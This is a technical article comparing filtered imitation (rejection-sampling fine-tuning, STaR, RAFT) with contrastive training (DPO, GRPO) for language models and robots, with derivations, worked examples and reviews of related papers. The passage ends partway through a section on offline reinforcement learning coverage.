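# Imitating Selected Good Outputs or Learning from Contrasts: When Each Is Enough to Train a Model

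## The two ways of training and the terms needed to compare them

Developers often improve a language model, or a controller for a robot or a game, by training it on its own output. They have the model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and then train it in one of two main ways. They can keep the good attempts and train the model to imitate them, or they can use the difference between better and worse attempts, so that the bad ones change the model too. Imitation is simpler to run and less likely to go wrong, so it is useful to know when it is enough and when the model can learn something from the contrast that it cannot learn by imitation.

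Suppose a language model writes eight answers to one math problem, and three are right. The trainer can delete the five wrong answers and train the model to copy the other three by making those texts more probable. Or the trainer can use all eight, making the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. A failed answer takes about as much computing to generate as a good one, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes throwing failures away as "wasted inference". It is less clear how much a model can learn from a failure. Most math problems have few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a model that has become less likely to make five particular mistakes may make a different one instead.

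### Policies, rewards and filtered imitation

A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the output is an answer, which the model builds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a robot, the situation is its sensor readings and the output is an action. The probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives output $y$ in situation $x$ is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

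*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model by raising the probability it assigns to given example outputs. Roboticists call the same method *behavioral cloning* (BC). It doesn't need a *reward*, a number $r(x,y)$ that scores an output $y$ for an input $x$. A *verifier* is a program or model that marks an output right or wrong, so its reward takes only two values.

*Filtered imitation* puts these together. The trainer samples outputs, keeps those that a score or check approves, and runs SFT on them. For language models the common name is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT). With a cutoff $b$ on the reward, the loss that training makes as small as possible is

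$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filtered}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[r(x,y)\ge b]\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of sampled prompts and outputs. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The output $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so the minus sign makes the loss large when the model gives an approved token a low probability.

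In the example, three answers enter this sum with weight 1 and five with weight 0. Replacing the five wrong answers with other wrong answers, or with gibberish, would therefore produce the same trained model. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the three correct answers must lower the probability of others, which may well include some of the failures, but the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

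Filters come in three common kinds:

- A *threshold* keeps every output whose score clears a fixed bar. A verifier's "right" is the simplest case.
- A *top fraction* ranks everything in the data and keeps the best part. *Decision Transformer* (2021) ranks recorded game and robot episodes by total reward and clones only the best X percent of the data, with X set to 10, 25 or 40.
- *Best-of-N* samples N outputs for each prompt and keeps the top one. This is the filter that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, use, with a learned reward model to do the ranking.

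The choice of selection rule affects which answers the model trains on. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, a threshold keeps none of them, while best-of-N keeps the least bad one. Taking the top fraction of answers across many prompts tends to favor easy prompts. Best-of-N avoids this by ranking answers within each prompt. Trainers can also filter for variety. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions per question, dropped those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, about 53 of the 100 solutions were correct, but only about 5 of those had distinct lists of equations.

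*Iterated filtered imitation* repeats the procedure, sampling each time from the model trained in the previous round. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes two versions: one retrains the original base model on the newest data every round, and the other continues training the latest model. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, retrain the base model each round. They report that this gives similar results on the trained task to continuing from the previous round's model, and transfers much better to other tasks.

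### Preference pairs and DPO

A *contrastive signal* raises the probability of some outputs and lowers that of others, so rejected outputs also shape the model. The smallest unit of data that can provide this signal is a *preference pair*, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked better (the chosen output, $y_w$) and one marked worse (the rejected output, $y_l$). If a prompt has three right answers and five wrong ones, they can form fifteen such pairs.

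The older way to use such pairs starts from an SFT model, fits a separate reward model to people's choices, and then runs reinforcement learning against that reward model with a penalty for drifting too far from the start. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss on the pairs themselves can replace the last two steps. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) minimizes

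$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and dividing by the number of pairs, $|\mathcal{D}|$, gives an average. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and the fraction inside $h_\theta$ measures how much more or less probable an output has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the policy to the reference model.

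At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the chosen output becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.63. It falls to the same value if the chosen output instead becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the objective can therefore improve while the chosen output becomes less probable. In filtered imitation, the loss can fall only if some approved token becomes more probable.

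Each step of DPO raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the model ranks the two. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

Reinforcement learning works on the reward directly. It adjusts the policy so that the average reward of the policy's own outputs goes up. The basic update, which goes by the name REINFORCE, samples $N$ outputs $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from the current policy and sets

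$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x), \qquad A_i = r(x,y_i) - c$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of output $y_i$ fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The *advantage* $A_i$ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. The *baseline* $c$ is a number that the trainer subtracts from every reward.

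Whether failures affect training here depends on how the trainer scores them. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, with no baseline, the eight advantages are three ones and five zeros, the same weights as in the filter. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *STaR* that the filter in their own method of iterated filtered imitation is a 0/1 reward in a policy gradient, and that it discards the gradient of every failed sample. If wrong answers score −1 instead, as in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the update also lowers the probability of the five wrong answers, though on fresh samples the two scoring schemes give updates with the same average direction.

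*GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization, builds the comparison in. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it scores each sampled answer against the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th answer, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. With three right answers out of eight, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The full method adds a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far on one batch of samples, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

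The advantages depend on how hard the problem is. If only one answer in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven are right, the one failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore gives an answer more weight when its outcome is rare in the group. A plain filter gives every right answer a weight of 1, so easy problems, which produce more right answers, take up more of the training. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that drops such groups for this reason.

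### Where imitation ends

Trainers often have finer scores than right and wrong, and some use them as weights. Suppose the three good answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the trainer multiplies each answer's term in the SFT loss by its score. This is still imitation, because the weighted loss has a definite target: the first answer has half the probability, the second a third and the last a sixth. Once the policy matches that target, further training on the batch doesn't improve the loss. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses quality scores in much the same way, sampling better examples more often during ordinary SFT.

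When a failed answer has a negative weight, its term in the objective keeps improving without limit as the answer gets rarer. Going from one in ten to one in a hundred improves the term exactly as much as going from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Le Roux and colleagues show that on a fixed stock of old samples the objective therefore has no upper bound, and that without safeguards training ends in a degenerate model. Removing the failures restores the bound. The danger is much smaller on fresh samples, because an answer that the model has almost stopped giving hardly ever appears in the next batch.

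The two ways of training differ in whether any answer gets a negative weight. If all the weights are zero or positive, the model is learning to copy some answers more than others, however elaborate the weighting.

Failures can still influence filtered imitation without entering the loss. In best-of-N, the selected output has to score higher than the rejected ones. In STaR, when the model fails a problem, the trainer gives it the correct answer as a hint, has it write new reasoning toward that answer, and trains it on the new text with the hint removed. The failed attempt determines which problems get a hint, but its text never enters the loss, so STaR counts as imitation by the test of the weights.

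### Four things that comparisons mix

An experiment that compares "imitation" with "reinforcement learning" usually changes several things at once. Four of them need separating: whether the loss includes failed outputs, whether samples are freshly generated during training, how finely credit is assigned, and where the quality judgements come from.

| Method | Failures in the loss? | Samples | Credit | Judge |
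|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | No | People or another model | Whole output | Whoever chose the demonstrations |
| Top-fraction cloning | No | Old recordings | Whole episode | Total reward |
| RFT | No | Starting model, once | Whole answer | Answer check |
| RAFT | No | Current model, every round | Whole answer | Reward model |
| DPO, original form | Yes | Starting model, once | Whole answer | Human choices |
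| GRPO, original form | Yes | Current model | Whole answer or step | Reward model |
| GRPO with a verifier | Yes | Current model | Whole answer | Answer check |

Samples are *on-policy* when they come from the model in training and *off-policy* otherwise. In practice this is a matter of degree. Trainers commonly take several steps on one batch, so by the last step the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. Xiong and colleagues note that this makes even RAFT partly off-policy. Both ways of training can use fresh samples. Filtered imitation can sample from the current model at every step, and trainers can run DPO in rounds, with new pairs from the latest model each time.

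Credit refers to which parts of an output a training method rewards or penalizes. If a ten-line solution goes wrong in line nine, a method that scores whole answers penalizes all ten lines equally, including the eight good ones. Imitation has the opposite problem, because it copies all of an answer that is right by luck, even if a line in the middle is bad. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a finer scheme, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward.

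A verifier, a reward model and a panel of people can rate the same eight answers differently, but ratings from any of them can be used for either kind of training. For example, people can pick answers for the model to copy, and a verifier's ratings can be used to pair a right answer with a wrong one for DPO.

*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT, RFT, DPO and GRPO as one formula, in which the methods differ only in the source of the data, the source of the reward, and the coefficient on each token. It then compares RFT with online RFT, which differs only in sampling from the current model, and online RFT performs clearly better. GRPO in turn outperforms online RFT, which the paper credits to GRPO's varying positive and negative coefficients. But the two methods also used different rewards. Online RFT used verdicts from an answer check, while GRPO used graded scores from a reward model. The reward model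 was trained on the answer check's verdicts, so the two rewards may have been similar. Still, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from making failed outputs less likely and how much came from finer scores.

### Coverage, horizon and pass@k

*Coverage* describes how well the data include what a good policy would do. The idea comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. For example, a delivery robot might have a log of a thousand trips, where the shortest route goes through a side door. If the robot used the door on twenty trips, the log covers the good route thinly, but a filter that keeps the fastest trips will still find it. If it never used the door, the log has no example of that route to copy, however the trips are filtered. Theorists measure the worst shortfall in coverage with a coefficient, C*,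 which equals 1 for expert data. For language models, Dong and colleagues argue that no fixed dataset is likely to cover the best policy, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially, so they sample new answers from the model in every round.

The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of decisions in a task. Picking one answer from a list of four has a horizon of 1. A robot that crosses a warehouse in a hundred moves has a horizon of 100. If it gets each move right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes about 37 percent of its trips. For language models, the horizon depends on what counts as a decision. A 500-token answer has a horizon of 500 if each token is a decision, or 1 if the whole answer is.

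*Pass@k* is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. If a model solves four of ten problems with one try each, its pass@1 is 40 percent. If it solves seven of them at least once with eight tries each, its pass@8 is 70 percent. Training that makes the model more reliable on those seven problems raises pass@1 without changing pass@8, which rises if the model starts to solve an eighth problem. For filtered imitation, pass@k with a large $k$ is also a rough measure of coverage, because a problem the model never solves provides no correct answers to imitate.

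### How the methods developed

Behavioral cloning is the oldest of these methods. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits its first formal statement to Pomerleau, whose ALVINN system steered a van with a neural network that had learned from a human driver. Weighting the copied actions by reward also predates language models. Qin and Springenberg trace it to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and by Peters and Schaal, on robot control, in 2007. In offline reinforcement learning, *Decision Transformer* introduced top-fraction cloning in 2021, mainly as a baseline for comparison, because the best fraction could only be found by running the policies. A version for language models followed in 2022, when Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. RAFT, RFT and ReST followed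 in 2023. ReST, by Gulcehre and colleagues, raises its score threshold in successive training steps, and Singh and colleagues simplified it to a right-or-wrong filter at the end of that year. Preference training developed over the same period. Developers first fitted reward models to human choices and ran reinforcement learning against them. DPO became available as a shortcut in 2023, and GRPO followed in 2024 for problems with checkable answers. By 2025, after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, GRPO had become the default in many open projects, often, as Xiong and colleagues complain, without a stated reason for preferring it to something simpler.

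## When the two objectives give the same answer

A short derivation connects filtered imitation with reinforcement learning. Its assumptions show when a trainer loses nothing by copying successes and ignoring failures.

### Filtered imitation as a lower bound on reward

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward of the policy's own outputs on some prompt, which is the quantity that reinforcement learning maximizes. A trainer who only has samples from the reference model can still estimate it, by weighting each sample by how much more probable the policy has made it:

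$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,r(y)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over outputs from the distribution in its subscript, and the formula omits the prompt to save space. The reference model must give nonzero probability to every output the policy might produce.

Every positive number $u$ satisfies $u \ge 1+\log u$, with equality only at $u=1$. Putting the probability ratio in place of $u$ gives, for rewards that are never negative,

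$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on $\theta$. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the other term averages the log-probabilities of the right answers, which is the negative of the filtered SFT loss. So lowering that loss raises a lower bound on the average reward. Qin and Springenberg apply this argument to language models. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from the same framework, called reward-weighted regression.

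The floor touches the true reward at the start of training, when policy and reference model are identical, and drops away from it as they separate. Qin and Springenberg treat this looseness as a defect of SFT, but a loose bound can still have its maximum in the right place. Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly 30 percent of the time. The trainer has unlimited samples and a perfect verifier, and the model can fit the approved answers exactly. After one round, every right answer has its old probability divided by 0.3, every wrong answer has probability zero, and the model is right 100 percent of the time. The bound at that point is only

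$$0.3\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{0.3}\right)\approx 0.66$$

For a base model that is right 1 percent of the time, the bound after the same perfect round is about 0.06. The bound falls short because of how far the model has moved from the base model, and there is no reward left to gain in either case.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model approaches the same policy as the penalty weakens. Its optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a 0/1 reward, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so a model that starts out right 30 percent of the time becomes right 76 percent of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 99.99 percent at $\beta=0.1$. Both methods preserve the relative probabilities of the right answers.

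Filtering is therefore sufficient on every prompt where the base model sometimes succeeds, given unlimited samples, a perfect check and exact fitting. If training on contrasts does better in practice, the advantage must come from the failure of one of these assumptions, and all of them fail to some degree. With eight samples per prompt, a model that is right 30 percent of the time produces no right answer for about 6 percent of such prompts. At a success rate of 1 percent, that share is 92 percent. Exact fitting also applies only to the training prompts, and the derivation guarantees nothing about new prompts, which developers mostly care about.

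### When a success can be luck

Qin and Springenberg give an example in which one round of filtering falls short. A player chooses between a left lever, which pays 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and a right lever, which always pays 1. The reference policy pulls each equally often. Among the pulls that paid, right outnumbers left two to one, so a policy that imitates them exactly pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, while the best policy earns 1. The filter correctly identifies which pulls paid, but a payout is weak evidence that the pull was a good choice.

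A trainer can get past this by repeating the filter. Each round of sampling from the new policy and filtering doubles the odds in favor of the right lever, so its share goes from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9 and on toward 1. No pull ever gets a negative weight, but each round needs fresh samples. This fits a remark by Le Roux and colleagues that training without negative examples keeps the policy near its data and limits progress until the next round of sampling.

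Qin and Springenberg's own remedy, *importance-weighted SFT* (iw-SFT), avoids the resampling. It multiplies each approved output's term in the objective by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the policy in training. As $q$ approaches the policy, the lower bound becomes exact. In the lever example, once the policy pulls right two thirds of the time, the weights double the influence of right pulls relative to left pulls, so the two-to-one data count as four to one. The old samples then give the same result as a second round of sampling and filtering would. The denominator supplies the information about failures, because anyone who knows how often the reference policy tried each lever, and how often each appears among the successes, can work out how often each one failed. Qin and Springenberg describe this less exactly, as recovering information from discarded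 failures. All the weights are still positive, so iw-SFT remains a form of imitation.

The weights are hard to control on long outputs because the ratio for a whole text is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 percent more probable, the text's weight grows about 21,000-fold. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and smooth the weights, which loosens the bound.

Qin and Springenberg tested iw-SFT on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,000 curated reasoning examples. Ordinary SFT on the same examples had scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 60.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With the weights, the scores were 66.7 and 64.1 percent. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain there is three more problems solved. On GPQA Diamond, the ordinary SFT model reached 63.6 percent when its developers extended its reasoning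 by inserting the word "Wait". A different model had written the examples, and Qin and Springenberg couldn't compute that model's probabilities, so they used their own starting model as the reference. Their weights are therefore a rough substitute for the ones in the derivation.

Their results on simulated robots show how much the weights add beyond a simpler change, sampling better recordings more often. On mixed-quality recordings of a two-legged walker, SFT on the top tenth scored 58.8, quality sampling raised that to 66.2, and adding the weights raised it to 75.8. For a hopping robot, the three scores were 79.0, 84.9 and 85.0, so the weights added almost nothing. On expert recordings, all three methods performed about equally well.

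### Where DPO ends up

We can also write down DPO's optimum, and comparing it with the target of imitation shows what the rejected outputs contribute. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives this optimum when chosen and rejected outputs are drawn independently from two distributions, $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and $\pi_{\text{rejected}}$.

Take any two outputs $a$ and $b$. The data contain the pair with $a$ chosen in proportion to $\pi_{\text{chosen}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{rejected}}(b)$, and with $b$ chosen in proportion to $\pi_{\text{chosen}}(b)\,\pi_{\text{rejected}}(a)$. The DPO loss is that of a classifier predicting which of the two won, and it is lowest when the predicted odds equal the odds in the data. With $h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ as before, this means

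$$\beta\,[h(a)-h(b)]=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(b)}$$

For this to hold for every pair of outputs, the policy has to be

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, the two copies of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the optimum of DPO is $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. Imitating the chosen outputs has the same optimum.

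The independence assumption is only approximate when people compare two samples from one model. Suppose the reference model writes formally half the time, and people prefer a formal answer to an informal one 75 percent of the time. Then 62.5 percent of chosen answers and 37.5 percent of rejected ones are formal. At $\beta=1$, the formula gives a model that writes formally 73.5 percent of the time, while the exact DPO optimum is 75 percent. Imitating the chosen answers gives 62.5 percent.

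The formula breaks down when chosen and rejected outputs never overlap, which happens whenever a trainer uses a perfect verifier to pair right answers with wrong ones. The ratio is then infinite for every right answer and zero for every wrong one. The loss keeps falling as the gap between right and wrong answers widens, so it has no finite optimum, and the final model depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. The loss also doesn't determine how probability should be divided among the right answers. Filtered imitation keeps their old proportions. DPO would do the same, at any $\beta$, if the rejected answers were a random sample of the reference model's output, right ones included.

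The two methods can also change a model in opposite directions. Suppose half of the reference model's answers contain a bulleted list, and the chosen answers come from another model that uses lists in 30 percent of its answers. Answers with and without lists are otherwise alike. The table shows the share of answers with lists after training, for different rates of lists among the rejected answers.

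| Lists among rejected answers | Imitation of chosen | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 79% | 94% |

In the bottom row, lists are three times as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones, while answers without lists are slightly less common among the chosen (0.7 against 0.9). At $\beta=1$, DPO's optimum therefore has shares of answers with and without lists proportional to $3\times0.5=1.5$ and $0.78\times0.5=0.39$, so 79 percent of answers contain lists. Imitation lowers the model's share of lists from 50 percent to 30, while DPO raises it above the share in either set of answers. Pan and colleagues report that practitioners often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the optimum would put a list in practically every answer.

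Whether that is a good outcome depends on why the two sets differ. If lists make answers better, DPO has learned an improvement that copying the chosen answers would not reveal. But if the chosen answers merely came from a model with a different style, DPO has exaggerated an incidental difference. Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula, and from experiments in which improving the chosen answers helped more than making the rejected ones worse, that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. That is true when the optimum equals $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, but in general the formula allows a model to go well beyond its chosen examples, in a helpful or harmful direction.

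Pan and colleagues also study a version in which the chosen outputs stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. For small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately that of SFT on the chosen outputs plus a mild penalty for leaving the reference model, and in their tests the two methods gave nearly identical scores. The reason is that pushing down a model's own samples indiscriminately has no average effect. If a model gives two outputs with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the average gradient of the log-probability over its own samples is

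$$p\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{-\nabla p}{1-p}=0$$

The same cancellation happens with any number of outputs, because probabilities sum to one. A rejected sample therefore carries information only if it was rejected for some reason other than where it came from.

### Reinforcement learning as a detour

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this result for SPIN, which treats human demonstrations as chosen and the model's own samples as rejected. If the loss is linear in the gap between the two, the average update is the same as in SFT. The theorem holds for any kind of model.

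Their main theorems compare two ways of learning from preference pairs. The offline method is DPO or a close relative, and the older, online method uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. Both methods use the rejected outputs, so the theorems concern whether a separate reward model and fresh samples add anything when the data already contains the contrast, rather than how imitation compares with contrast.

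Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning adds nothing over the offline route in an idealized setting, where the possible reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of the possible policies. Fitting a reward model is then the same problem as fitting a policy, so if the offline route finds a policy $\hat\pi$, the best reward model is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output has its optimum at a policy proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$, which is $\hat\pi$. For example, if the offline route gives two summaries probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are $\ln 0.8$ and $\ln 0.2$, and reinforcement learning turns these back into 0.8 and 0.2. A similar theorem equates the online route with DPO when there is a reference model and the policy class contains the best solution. Both theorems assume exact optimization,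 but they hold for any number of preference pairs, however well the pairs cover the possible outputs.

In practice the online route usually works better. Swamy and colleagues tried to reproduce the idealized conditions with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters that summarize forum posts. The reward model shared the policy's architecture, starting point and data, with one added layer that outputs a score. For the online route, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both routes used the same optimizer, settings and number of steps. Online training still produced clearly better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO on the same human judgments.

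Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for this gap. Fresh samples alone don't explain it, because their labels come from a reward model that has seen only the original pairs and so can't contain new information about what people prefer. They accept that offline DPO's weaker control of the distance from the reference model contributes, but the gap remained even though both of their routes used the same regularizer. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts hardly changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make the optimization easier. Reward models' better use of varied data doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since online training still improved on offline DPO when they replaced the human comparisons with a narrow set made only of the SFT model's summaries, judged by GPT-4o.

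The experiments supported the remaining explanation, that reward models generalize better than policies. A reward model that scores the whole text predicted held-out preferences more accurately than one built from a policy's token probabilities, and it was better at picking the best of many samples. Swamy and colleagues think this restates the puzzle, because it doesn't explain why two models with the same data and architecture differ.

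### Checking and generating

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that many tasks have a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognizing a good output takes a simpler rule than producing one. In their maze example, a model that judges routes has to learn only that good ones reach the goal without crossing a wall, and a few examples may be enough for that, while a model that walks the maze has to learn which way to turn in every cell. If neural networks learn simple rules from less data, the reward model will be accurate before the policy is. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while an offline method has to search all possible policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that an offline method restricted to the same smaller set would find the same answer, but they know of no practical way to impose that restriction without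 first fitting a reward model.

If this account is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. In one test, models wrote two-word summaries, which takes most of the planning out of writing, and online training gained about one percentage point at best. Another test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge would need to know the human summary to apply this measure, and a model that knew that summary could write it out. Online training gained nothing in this test, although more offline training still helped a little.

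Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for one method to beat another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human summary of a new post, so its scores may just have been inaccurate, which would hurt online training under almost any theory. More direct evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as ones of equal size, as one would expect if judging summaries is simple. The account also implies that the gap should close with enough human judgments, but it stayed at 10 to 12 points across the amounts of data that Swamy and colleagues tried. They infer that summarization needs far more data than they had, which may be right, but a constant gap doesn't support that inference.

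Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that such a difference in data needs can exist. In their task, only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. After $n$ preference pairs, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use few features has an error on the order of $(k\log d)/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the difference is roughly a hundredfold, ignoring constants. They also show that the advantage can reverse, even with unlimited data. If the reward model is too limited to express what people want but the policy class contains the best policy, DPO finds that policy and the online route may miss it. If the policy is the limited one, the online route does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. A developer who pairs a large policy with a small reward model is therefore relying on the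 preferences being simple enough for the small model to capture.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the generation-verification account. A policy trained with DPO can also act as a judge, scoring each output by the change in its log-probability. If such judges were weak because they also had to learn to generate, they should do badly on tasks where generating is very hard. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. On new networks, the policy-based judge told right routes from wrong ones with 99.3 percent accuracy, against 98.0 percent for a separate reward model, even though it failed to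 generate any correct routes. Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of such judges to their dependence on exact wording, since raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase. By this explanation, a separate reward model can still be the better judge of summaries, but for a different reason from the one Swamy and colleagues give.

Their result also shows a limit of learning from contrasts. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank every right answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of right answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta=0.1$ that factor is about 2.7, so a model that was right once in a million tries could learn to rank every answer correctly and still be right fewer than three times in a million. Filtered imitation can't lower its loss without making the answers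 it imitates more likely, but at one success in a million tries it would have almost no right answers to imitate.

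## What offline reinforcement learning theory proves about coverage and poor demonstrations

Offline reinforcement learning theory deals mostly with recordings from robots and games. It shows how much worse a learner does when its data cover little of the good behavior. It also shows when learning from the failures can make up for that.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built their analysis on the coverage coefficient $C^*$. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the recorded data with that situation and action. Then $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

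$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^*\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

For expert data the two shares agree, so $C^*=1$. If the best policy takes some action three times as often as it appears in the data, $C^*$ is at least 3. If the data never include that action, $C^*$ is infinite.

### A single decision

When there is only one decision to make, $C^*$ is one divided by the best action's share of the data. Suppose a delivery robot has a log of 1,000 trips. On 900 of them it took the main road, which always scores 0.5. On the other 100 it tried 100 different side roads, once each, and each side road scores 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The main road is the best choice, so $C^*$ is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

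About 25 side roads will have a perfect record after their single trip. A trainer who picks the road with the highest average score picks one of these, and the robot's expected score falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A filter that keeps only the top-scoring trips has the same problem, because every trip it keeps was lucky. Copying the most common action gives the right answer here without using the scores.

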